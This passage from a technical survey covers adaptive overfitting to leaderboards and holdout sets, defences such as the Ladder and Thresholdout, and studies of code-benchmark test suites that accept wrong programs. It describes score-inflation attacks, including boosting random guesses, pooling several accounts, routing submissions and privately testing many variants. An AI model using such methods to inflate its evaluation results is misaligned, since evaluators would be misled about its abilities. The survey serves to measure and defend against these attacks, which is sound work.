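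If the oracle also gives one of four reasons for each rejection, there are more than a million possible histories after ten submissions, and each could lead to a different eleventh program. The same guarantee for 1,000 submissions then requires about 139,000 tests.

### Submissions fixed in advance and adaptive submissions

Evaluators usually score a model on many problems and publish the scores on a leaderboard. Machine-learning researchers call the hidden problems a holdout set. Below, n is the number of hidden items (for code, whole problems), and a model's true score is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar items.

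If the evaluator fixes all k models before anyone sees a score, the largest error grows like √(log k / n). By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). For n = 500 and 95% confidence, a single score is within 6.1 points of the truth. With k = 1,000 models, all the scores are within 10.3 points, which is less than twice the margin for a single score.

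A plain holdout reports every score exactly. When submissions are adaptive, its error can grow like √(k/n) for k submissions and n items. For k = 1,000 and n = 500 this is 1.41, which guarantees nothing because scores only run from 0 to 1. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate the problem by combining many random guesses and favouring those that happened to score well. On yes-or-no items, the combination's true score stays at 50%, but its reported score rises to roughly 79% for 500 items and 1,000 guesses, by a normal approximation. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran a slightly stronger version against 1,000 items and reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

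Honest analysts can make the same mistake. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who wants to predict a yes-or-no label from 10,000 measurements. The analyst uses the holdout to check which measurements seem correlated with the label, then builds a predictor from the best 500. The labels were coin tosses, so no predictor could be expected to beat 50%, but this one scored above 63% on the holdout of 10,000 items.

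### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy starts from the observation that a leaderboard only has to be right about the best submission so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, has one setting, a margin η, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the best announced score by more than η, announce it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
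3. Otherwise, announce the old best score again.

With a margin of 5 points, submissions that score 60, 62, 58, 67 and 69 produce the announcements 60, 60, 60, 65 and 65. The second submitter learns only that their submission did not beat the first by more than 5 points.

For a suitable margin, the announced score stays within an error of order

*(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)*

of the true best score, however the author chooses the submissions. The proof counts possible transcripts. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times. Anyone who wants to write down the whole exchange can list the rounds with an improvement and the new score in each, because in every other round the answer was a repeat. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 submissions, the list takes fewer than 190 bits, while 1,000 exact scores on 500 items take up to 9,000. Few possible transcripts mean few possible submissions, and Hoeffding's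 inequality covers all of them at once.

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, but the cube root makes the bound shrink slowly as hidden items are added. For n = 500 and k = 1,000, even the best choice of margin guarantees only that the announced score is within about 45 points of the truth. Zheng, who tightened the bound slightly, estimates that reducing the error to one point requires a million hidden items. These are worst-case figures, and Zheng knew of no attack that causes as much error as the bound allows. When Blum and Hardt ran their own attack against 4,000 items, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance, while the method used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, gave a badly inflated score.

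They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's. A few places changed in the top ten, but the differences were not statistically significant. There was little overfitting in that contest, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting. Both experiments used a variant of the Ladder that sets its margin from the data, and Zheng later found an attack on that variant.

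### The reusable holdout and the limits of any method

With the Ladder, authors learn nothing about submissions that fail to set a record. Thresholdout, the reusable holdout from Dwork and colleagues, returns a score for any submission, as long as the author also has visible data from the same source. If the submission's scores on the visible and hidden data roughly agree, Thresholdout returns the visible score, which the author already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

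Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a model solves 90% of the practice problems. If it also solves 88% of the hidden ones, the reply is 90%. If it solves only 70% of them, the reply is a number close to 70%, and the author has one fewer warning left. The threshold is also noisy, so that no reply depends much on any single hidden item. The proof relies on this property, called differential privacy. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of warnings grows more slowly than n². In the coin-toss simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues used smaller settings than their proof requires.

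Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved in 2014 that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptively chosen questions from n data items. In the same year, Thomas Steinke and Ullman lowered the limit to about n², which for 500 items is 250,000 questions, ignoring constants. Both theorems concern a hostile questioner who already knows the data's distribution, which few real authors do. The Ladder avoids the limit because it doesn't estimate every submission's score.

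In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the Ladder by adding noise to both the comparison and the announced score. This reduces the error from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). With a million items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 0.4 points instead of 1. Hardt also proved that no leaderboard that announces scores close to the measured ones can beat n^(−1/3), so the noise, or something like it, is necessary. Going below n^(−0.4) would improve the best known methods for answering adaptive questions in general, which researchers had failed to do for years. A gap remains between n^(−0.4) and the error of order n^(−1/2) that occurs even when submissions are fixed in advance.

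All these guarantees assume that the evaluator knows who is behind each submission. If the Ladder keeps a separate record for each account, a participant with M accounts can pool what the accounts reveal. In Zheng's bound, the error grows with the cube root of M, so eight accounts double it. If the participant uses a new account for every submission, the Ladder is no better than a plain holdout. Publishing only exact ranks instead of scores doesn't help, because a participant can compare two accounts. Blum and Hardt mention a version that doesn't need to assume honest accounts, because it keeps one record per place on the leaderboard instead of one per team.

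### How much overfitting do contests show?

In 2015, Google Research's *The reusable holdout* called unreliable leaderboards "a widely observed phenomenon in machine learning competitions". Four years later, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil, Hardt and colleagues looked for the phenomenon in 120 Kaggle contests and found little of it.

Kaggle divides each contest's test items into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part, whose scores it releases at the end. If contestants have overfitted to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. Roelofs and colleagues examined 34 contests scored by accuracy in detail. In most, the average gap was within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, and in each, the test set was very small or the split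 was not properly random.

Contest results can be far better than the worst case. A speech-recognition contest received 24,263 submissions (k) on 3,171 public items (n), so √(k/n) was 2.8. Yet among the top tenth of submissions, private scores were slightly higher than public ones. In an insurance contest of similar size, the top submissions scored lower on the private part than on the public part, but only by about one point.

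Researchers have also rebuilt image-recognition test sets with new images, following the original procedure. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reviews the results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every model scored substantially lower on the new images, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. This included recent models, whose developers had had the most time to adapt to the old set. On CIFAR-10, the best models lost the least. The drop is more likely due to slight differences between the new and old images than to years of reuse, which should have lowered the newest models' scores the most.

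The textbook offers two partial explanations for why the overfitting is mild. One is that researchers mostly react to clear improvements on the best published result, as if they were using the Ladder. The other is that models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that they agree on individual items far more often than their accuracies alone would imply. A thousand similar models cover far fewer possibilities than a thousand random guesses, so they are less likely to fit the test set by accident. Both explanations depend on how people build models, and an automated search for higher scores may not work the same way.

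The contests that showed little overfitting were also large. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. The hand-written benchmark for Codex has 164 problems, and *VeriContest* has 1,006.

### Language-model leaderboards

Many language-model leaderboards report separate scores for several tasks, and users can weight them as they like. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this weakens the Ladder's protection. Only a few submissions can beat the record by a clear margin in a single ranking, but many more can be the best at something when there are several criteria. Suppose one model scores 90 on coding and 10 on mathematics, a second scores 60 on both, and a third scores 10 and 90. The second beats the first if both tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only mathematics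 counts. Each of the three therefore sets a record under some weighting, which releases information about the hidden data.

For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set has to grow with √k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

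Allouah and Duchi then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, which sends each question to one of two existing models. Choosing a model at random replaces guessing an answer at random, so the attack on yes-or-no labels can also be used on benchmarks where guessing is useless. Allouah and Duchi made 2,048 submissions to one benchmark and 32,768 to each of the others. They counted a false winner whenever the final router came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones.

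| Feedback to the attacker | Inflation of the best score (90th percentile, average of four benchmarks) | False winners |
|---|---|---|
| New records in the overall score only | 4.1 points | 49% |
| Task scores of every submission that no earlier one dominates | 8.4 points | 95% |

On HELM Lite, the restricted feedback produced false winners in 0.8% of trials and the richer feedback in 99.2%. These trials were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development.

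A laboratory can also inflate its score without adapting to anything, by testing many variants in private and publishing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers and let some companies test privately and withdraw the results. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points on the Arena's scale, and a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one that had submitted only once. Luck can also raise the best score on a holdout. If 20 models each have a true score of 50%, the best of them will score about 54% on 500 items.

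### Controls and what they cost

**Submission caps** limit k directly. Quan and colleagues allowed eight submissions per problem, and eight accept-or-reject verdicts carry at most eight bits. The cap penalizes honest participants who waste a submission by misreading the output format, and a determined participant can get around it by opening more accounts. Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting and question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable. But Kaggle already limited how often contestants could submit, so we can't tell from their data what happens without a cap.

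An evaluator can go further and require authors to specify every experiment in advance, which scientists call pre-registration. This restores the √(log k / n) error, but it prevents authors from learning from a result and trying again.

**Coarse verdicts** reduce the bits per submission. Rounding alone is too weak, since Blum and Hardt proved that their attack still works when the leaderboard rounds scores to 1/√n, which is 1.6 points for 4,000 items. Withholding small improvements works better, but it hides real progress. On 500 problems with a 5-point margin, an author can solve 25 more problems and see no change. Plain accept-or-reject verdicts leak the least, but they are also the least helpful, because a program that fails one test out of 246 gets the same verdict as a program that prints nothing. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests pass-or-fail replies for science, where researchers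 can explore open data and need the hidden data only to confirm a finding before they publish it. Programmers can work the same way if they have good visible tests.

**Fresh tests** cannot be fitted using earlier verdicts. They are easy to produce when a program can generate inputs and a trusted solution can supply the answers, but laborious when people have to write each problem. Scores from different test sets are also hard to compare, as the rebuilt image sets showed. If the oracle draws new tests for every submission, the same program may pass one day and fail the next, and its author may not be able to reproduce the failure.

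**A final set used once** gives a score that no earlier feedback has influenced. Netflix did this in its contest for predicting film ratings, which ran from 2006 to 2009 and drew 44,014 submissions. It kept about three million ratings secret, using half for the running leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner. Splitting the hidden data makes the feedback noisier because each leaderboard score is based on fewer items. In the photo-quality contest, the leaderboard used only 3,600 of the 12,000 test items, so its chance errors were 1.8 times as large as with all 12,000.

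That noise can mislead contestants who have done nothing wrong. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports its author's results in a Kaggle contest for language models. The author's submission with the best private score, 0.860, had a public score of only 0.844, while others had public scores of 0.852 to 0.856. The submission with the best public score had one of the worst private scores, so choosing a final entry by public score would have meant discarding the best model.

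## Experiments: the same programs judged by weaker and stronger oracles

Theory gives the number of tests needed to catch errors of a given size, but it doesn't show how common such errors are in model-written programs or how many of them evaluators' test suites miss. To measure this, researchers take programs that one oracle accepted, run them against a stronger oracle, and count the programs it rejects, called reversals.

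### What a reversal shows

Suppose a benchmark accepts 1,000 programs, and a contest site with more thorough tests rejects 60 of them. If all 60 rejections are right, at least 6% of the accepted programs are wrong. The true figure may be higher, because both sets of tests can miss the same bug.

The 6% figure depends on the second oracle's accuracy, because each of its false rejections inflates the count. The design also leaves out the programs that the first oracle rejected, and researchers would have to judge those again to measure the first oracle's false rejections. The figure applies only to one collection of programs, since another model would write a different share of wrong programs, with different bugs.

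When researchers checked early code benchmarks this way, they found that many programs had passed that should have failed. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind's paper on a model for contest problems, reported that wrong programs commonly passed because the tests covered too little. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 60% of the programs that passed the tests of APPS, an earlier benchmark, were wrong. AlphaCode's own dataset, CodeContests, gained extra tests through small changes to existing inputs, but 46% of the programs that passed its tests used a correct method that was too slow for the human-written tests.

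In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing benchmarks. One of these was HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that Chen and colleagues used to evaluate Codex. HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per problem. The enlarged version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). EvalPlus finds new inputs by mutating old ones and by differential testing, which runs several programs on the same input and checks whether their outputs differ. Pass rates fell by 15%, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*.

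Extra tests can lower a model's score but never raise it, because they can only turn acceptances into rejections. In *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on 232 problems from ICPC and China's National Olympiad in Informatics, with an average of 32 official tests per problem. Scores fell as they used more of the tests. Even the strongest models of the time, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost ground, which was not certain in advance. Bad test data is an unlikely explanation, because Wang and colleagues had checked the tests against contestants' correct programs.

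### Accepted programs that turned out to be wrong

Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from recent contest problems, and submitted them to LeetCode, an interview-practice site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard problems.

The same two oracles gave a much more reassuring result in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which asked models to repair programs with a known bug. The paper took 216 repairs that passed LiveCodeBench's tests but differed from the reference repair, submitted them to LeetCode, and found few errors. It suggests that this is because a repair starts from an almost correct program, so the tests only have to catch errors in what the model changed. A program written from scratch can be wrong anywhere, so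 an error rate measured on one kind of task may be far off for another, even with the same tests.

The official tests of contest sites also let wrong programs through. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 human-written programs that the Japanese site AtCoder had accepted as solutions to 106 problems. They gave five coding agents each problem's statement and one correct solution, and asked them to write tests. The agents saw neither the official tests nor the programs being audited.

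One of the agents, OpenAI's Codex (largely unrelated to the 2021 model of the same name), produced tests that 729 of the accepted programs consistently failed. Xie and colleagues then checked these failures. In 125 cases, nearly all on a single problem, a vote among other accepted programs showed that the test's expected output was wrong. Another 15 were rounding differences. That left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the sample, so almost one in five of the initial failures came from errors in the audit. The five agents together exposed 906 wrong programs (4.4%), after Xie and colleagues excluded 1,094 that failed only on inputs the problem forbids. Human reviewers checked 203 of the findings and overturned none.

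The official tests were still the better single oracle, since they caught 1,136 wrong programs that Codex's tests missed. In practice, the "stronger" and weaker oracles often each catch errors that the other misses.

Public sample tests are the weakest oracle in common use. In a second experiment, on 41 recent Codeforces problems, models wrote 596 programs that passed every public sample. At least 63 of them (11%) gave wrong answers or crashed on further tests, not counting programs that were only too slow.

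### How a test suite is built

Contest sites rarely publish their hidden tests, so most benchmark builders have to write their own. He and colleagues' method, which they used to build a dataset of 26,600 problems called HardTests, runs as follows:

1. A language model writes ten small inputs, imitating the examples in the problem statement.
2. The model writes generators, which are programs that produce larger inputs. Some draw random values from the permitted ranges, or aim for each category of answer, such as "yes" and "no". Others target the weaknesses of particular flawed solutions.
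3. The model writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. Inputs that fail this check are thrown away.
4. Up to eight human-written solutions run on the remaining inputs. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, their shared outputs become the expected outputs.
5. Where several outputs are correct, as in about a quarter of the problems, the model writes a checker.

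The whole procedure costs about 23 cents per problem in model fees.

He and colleagues explain the need for targeted generators with a problem about trees, which are networks that branch out from a root. The program must add up the distances from every node to the root. A naive program walks the whole path to the root for each node. In a random tree of 200,000 nodes, a typical path has about a dozen steps, so the naive program finishes after a few million steps. If the tree is one long chain, the same program needs 20 billion steps and runs out of time. A random generator will practically never produce that chain.

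Validators matter because a program's behaviour on a forbidden input doesn't show whether the program is correct. If a problem states that a network has no cycles, a correct solution may do anything when given a network with one. Writing validators takes effort, even for problems whose official tests are public. The USA Computing Olympiad publishes statements, test data and solutions but no validators or checkers. For *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), experienced contest programmers had to write a validator for every problem and custom checkers for six.

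Running several accepted programs is a further safeguard against invalid tests, because a single program may print something plausible for an invalid input, while several are likely to disagree. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) found that each additional correct program filtered out more invalid tests. The paper also gives a number of tests sufficient to tell all the known error patterns apart. This number is the rank of a table with a row for each known wrong program and a column for each test, with a 1 where the program fails the test and a 0 where it passes. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column can be computed by adding multiples of the others. Further tests are useful only against errors not yet collected.

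### Measuring the tests in both directions

He and colleagues also measured how often the finished tests reject correct programs, which a count of reversals does not show. They had three models each write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems, and used AtCoder's official tests and Codeforces' verdicts as ground truth. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. The table gives precision, then recall, in percent. TACO is another public dataset of contest problems. The human programs come from a separate set of 800 Codeforces problems.

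| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest problems | GPT-4o, average | Human programmers, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0 / 79.0 | 17.8 / 90.0 | 87.8 / 75.4 | 81.5 / 80.8 |
| CodeContests | 51.6 / 86.0 | 10.8 / 100 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 77.9 / 86.3 |
| HardTests | 79.2 / 91.7 | 55.9 / 95.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

On the hardest problems, 89% of the small Qwen model's programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong. HardTests lowered this to 44%, which is still far too high to rely on the programs. Removing the generators aimed at flawed solutions reduced average precision for the small model from 79.2% to 64.7% and barely changed recall.

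For human-written programs, the new tests were no more precise than TACO's. He et al. attribute this to fewer of the wrong human programs being too slow. Large targeted inputs are especially good at catching slow programs, but only 15% of the wrong human programs failed by running out of time, compared with 30% of the wrong model-written ones.

Better tests also matter in training, where each accepted program earns a reward. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same roughly 5,000 problems, once with HardTests and once with TACO's tests. On 105 other problems, pass@10 rose from 56.2% to 64.8% with HardTests and to 57.1% with TACO's tests. The TACO version's pass@1 fell slightly. Each problem accounts for about one percentage point, so the pass@10 gap is the only sizable difference.

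Adding tests also helped in a separate study. For 300 randomly chosen problems, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured the share of wrong programs that passed the tests. Generated tests cut the average share from 8.27% to 2.11%, and the number of problems where more than 5% of wrong programs passed fell from 81 to 27.

But more tests of the same kind eventually stop helping. Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 contest problems with an average of 37 wrong human submissions each. On the AtCoder problems among them, 100 random tests caught 83% of the wrong programs, and the curve had nearly flattened. They explain this by correlation between tests. If two tests tend to catch the same bugs, the second adds little, and n tests are worth only

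*n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

independent ones, where r is the average correlation. With r = 0.05, even a million tests are worth no more than 20. This is an approximation, and the cause lies less in the tests' number than in where they come from. A program that fails only on long chains will pass any quantity of random trees.

In SAGA, Ma and colleagues' remedy, a model analyzes correct human solutions and pairs of failed and corrected submissions, then writes generators for tests that target the mistakes it finds. Fifty such tests caught 94% of the wrong programs, but they caught every known wrong program on only 41% of the problems, compared with 22% for the 100 random tests. On 101 problems shared with LiveCodeBench, SAGA's tests lowered models' average scores by about a tenth and swapped two models in the ranking.

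### Three meanings of a correct expected output

Either part of a test, the input or the expected output, can be wrong. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, separate three standards of validity that other studies often run together:

- The model that writes the input also predicts the output.
- One accepted program computes the output.
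- Several independently written accepted programs all finish and agree on the output.

They compared the three using two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. On 114 contest problems, they checked the models' predicted outputs for inputs on which three accepted programs agreed. The predictions were right only 28% and 50% of the time, respectively, so an oracle built from them would often reject correct programs.

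Using one accepted program as the oracle avoids the model's arithmetic mistakes but does not detect invalid inputs. Liang and colleagues had each model write up to three tests, then added six automatic variations and kept the tests that caught the most wrong programs. With one reference program as the oracle, the variations appeared to raise the share of wrong programs caught by 11 to 13 points. When the researchers ran the other accepted programs on the same tests and removed the tests on which those programs disagreed, the gain shrank to about 2 points on one set of problems and vanished on another. Many of the varied inputs had broken the problem's rules, but the reference program still produced output for them, and any wrong program whose output differed was counted as caught. With the same number of candidates, asking the model for more tests beat varying the old ones by 6 to 19 points.

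Agreement between accepted programs is not proof either. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 inputs on which the accepted programs had disagreed, without knowing what the programs had done. They jointly judged 94.4% of such inputs invalid and 3.6% valid, after weighting for how the sample was drawn. On the valid inputs, an accepted program probably contained a bug.

### Oracles written by models

Most work that people give to AI agents doesn't come with accepted solutions, as contest problems do. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can write the oracle from only the task's instructions and environment. Their 222 tasks include calling software tools correctly, changing records in a simulated shop or bank, and repairing code. They judged the generated oracles on a total of 4,993 hidden examples, which included several valid ways of doing each task, ordinary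 mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the oracle.

Across 19 models, the oracles rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. GPT-6-astra had the best overall balance, accepting 67% of valid solutions and rejecting 95% of invalid ones. Scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54 in the common setup and 66 in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-sol scored 53 in the common setup and 26 in OpenAI's Codex.

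An oracle that rejects every solution catches all the invalid ones, so a high rejection rate does not prove that an oracle is strict. In the records for nine models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from such oracles, which accepted no solution to their task. In a task to handle a credit-card application, GPT-6-astra's oracle listed the tools an agent was permitted to use but omitted a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. Another oracle had to count the office items in an order and left out headphones.

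The models had tested their oracles before submitting them. Yin and colleagues traced 16 such failures. In eight, the model had tried only solutions that fitted its own mistaken assumption. In the other eight, the model submitted the oracle even though it had never accepted a valid solution. The cases were chosen to explain failures, so they don't show how common each cause is, but they do suggest the simple precaution of trying several different valid solutions on any oracle before trusting it.

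### Would maintainers merge the code?

A person can also serve as the stronger oracle. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A model proposes a patch (a change to the project's code), and the patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four active maintainers of three of the projects review 296 model-written patches. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

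Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divides every approval rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower under review than under the automated tests.

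Only some of the refusals expose false acceptances. Some patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, and the tests missed those errors. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. The models also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and METR expects better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the proportions may be different now.

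Project tests can also reject valid fixes, because developers often wrote them to check one particular change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out. In METR's study, the maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

### Small error rates and many samples

An oracle that accepts 2% of wrong programs may be reliable when half of the programs it checks are correct, but not when correct programs are rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries. Out of 100,000 programs, 100 are correct and 99,900 are wrong. The oracle accepts the 100 correct ones and about 1,998 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted programs are wrong.

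Drawing more samples doesn't change this proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a system that draws N programs and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Let p be the chance that a program is correct, t the share of correct programs that the oracle accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Write a = pt for the chance that a program is both correct and accepted, and s = pt + (1 − p)f for the chance that it is accepted at all. The submitted program is then correct with probability

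*(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).*

The second factor is the chance that the oracle accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and it sets a ceiling. With p = 0.001, t = 1 and f = 0.02, the formula gives:

| Programs drawn (N) | At least one is correct | The submitted one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
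| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 4.8% |

For 95% of the accepted programs to be correct, the oracle could accept at most about one in every 19,000 wrong programs. The generated tests cut false acceptances from 8.27% to 2.11%, but on a problem this hard, that would reduce the share of accepted programs that are wrong only from 98.8% to 95.5%.

Success rates this low occur in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem and found many mathematics problems that models rarely answered correctly. Difficulty also varies widely between problems. Iyengar calculates from the same data that Llama-3-8B's average success rate on a single try is 27%. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the real figure is 61%, because on a third of the problems the model almost never succeeds.

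False acceptance rates also vary across problems, so the 95% is a guide to one kind of problem rather than to a whole benchmark. An average of 2% may mean that most test suites reject every wrong program while a few accept many. Sampling would then work well on most problems and badly on those few.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated the ceiling with real programs. They drew at least 200 programs per problem and used HumanEval's original tests as the oracle and HumanEval+ as ground truth. Accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several weak models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-try accuracy, so no amount of sampling could have closed the gap. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

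They then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passes the tests. Each further attempt could produce a correct program or a harmful one, and harm becomes more likely relative to success as attempts increase, because the problems that need many attempts are the hard ones, where false acceptances are most common. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing time was treated as free. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a correct one, the best choice for some weak models was to make no attempts.

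Iyengar's analysis of the HumanEval data seems to contradict this, but the two results use different denominators. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are subtler and pass more often, but it makes far fewer of them. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. An evaluator therefore can't measure an oracle's error rate on one model and reuse it for another.

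Oracles' mistakes tend to coincide, which limits how much a second oracle helps. If their mistakes were unrelated, two oracles that each accept 2% of wrong programs would jointly accept only 0.04%, and 71% of the accepted programs in the example above would be correct. But when Iyengar had eight language models judge answers to mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one brought no benefit on those problems, but it raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points on a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less.

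False rejections matter most when there are few attempts. Iyengar also studied an agent that fixes SWE-bench issues and a language model that screens its patches. With one attempt per issue, screening lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it discarded correct patches and had no others to replace them. A lenient screen worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one worked better with four or more.

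## Field experience: sending model code to official contest judges

Contest sites judge programs from anyone with an account, so an evaluator can get verdicts from the official tests without having a copy of them. Two benchmarks published in early 2025 together relied on up to about 160,000 such verdicts. These were more reliable than verdicts from most home-made tests, but the sites' rules and limits have since led evaluators to do much of the work with local copies of the judge.

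### Why researchers used the official judge

Quan and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, had three reasons for grading solutions to their benchmark, CodeElo, on Codeforces. First, skilled contestants write the site's tests and often aim them at plausible wrong solutions. Second, the site has checkers for the roughly 30% of problems with several right answers, and interactors for interactive problems. Third, models' programs run on the same platform as human contestants' programs. A program that meets the time limit on a laboratory's own machines might be too slow on Codeforces, or the reverse.

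A program's speed noticeably affects the results. When Quan and colleagues let models choose a programming language, nearly all chose Python more than 95% of the time. Human contestants mostly use C++, which runs faster. Every model the team tried in both languages got a higher rating in C++, so the team asks for C++ in its benchmark.

### How CodeElo worked

CodeElo uses 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024. Quan and colleagues chose recent contests to limit contamination and left out the hardest division because most models failed even its easiest problems. A bot submitted each program to Codeforces and read the verdict.

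Quan and colleagues describe their cap of eight attempts per problem as a compromise. They say that more submissions could clutter the platform and slow it down for other users, and that the benefit of extra attempts shrinks quickly by the time a model has had 32. They accept that the cap may make the ratings slightly too low, since human contestants may keep trying as long as a solution is worth more than its penalties.

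Eight attempts at each of 387 problems come to 3,096 submissions per model, or 102,168 for all 33 models. These are upper limits, because attempts can stop once a problem is solved. But all but two models solved fewer than 17% of the problems within eight attempts, so the real total was probably not much lower.

To compare models with people, the team converted each contest result into an Elo rating, a measure of skill that comes from chess. A participant with a 400-point lead over another should finish ahead ten times out of eleven. If a model takes place m among n contestants with ratings r₁ to rₙ, its rating r for that contest is the solution of

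*m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400)).*

Each term is the chance that contestant i beats a participant rated r, so the sum is roughly that participant's expected place. Most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points between contests, because a model that solves very few problems gains a lot from solving one more. Averaging over 54 contests reduced this to about 50 points. The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, reached 1,578, ahead of 89% of human participants. Most of the others, all from 2024 or earlier, ranked in the lowest quarter.

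### "Zero false positives"

Quan and colleagues claim that CodeElo achieves "zero false positives". This is true by definition if "correct" means "accepted by Codeforces", because the benchmark never accepts a program that Codeforces rejects. But the paper gives no evidence about the official tests themselves, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that every accepted program is right on every permitted input.

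CodeElo's use of the official Codeforces judge probably doesn't rule out accepting wrong programs. An audit of AtCoder by coding agents found errors in 2.9% to 4.4% of human-written programs that had passed the official tests. The rate on Codeforces may differ, but there is no reason to expect it to be zero. Codeforces users can look for such errors by hacking, which means supplying an input meant to make someone else's program fail. One active user, djm03178, writes of trying to hack hundreds of submissions. CodeElo did eliminate the extra error that weaker home-made tests would have added.

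### ProBench and later studies

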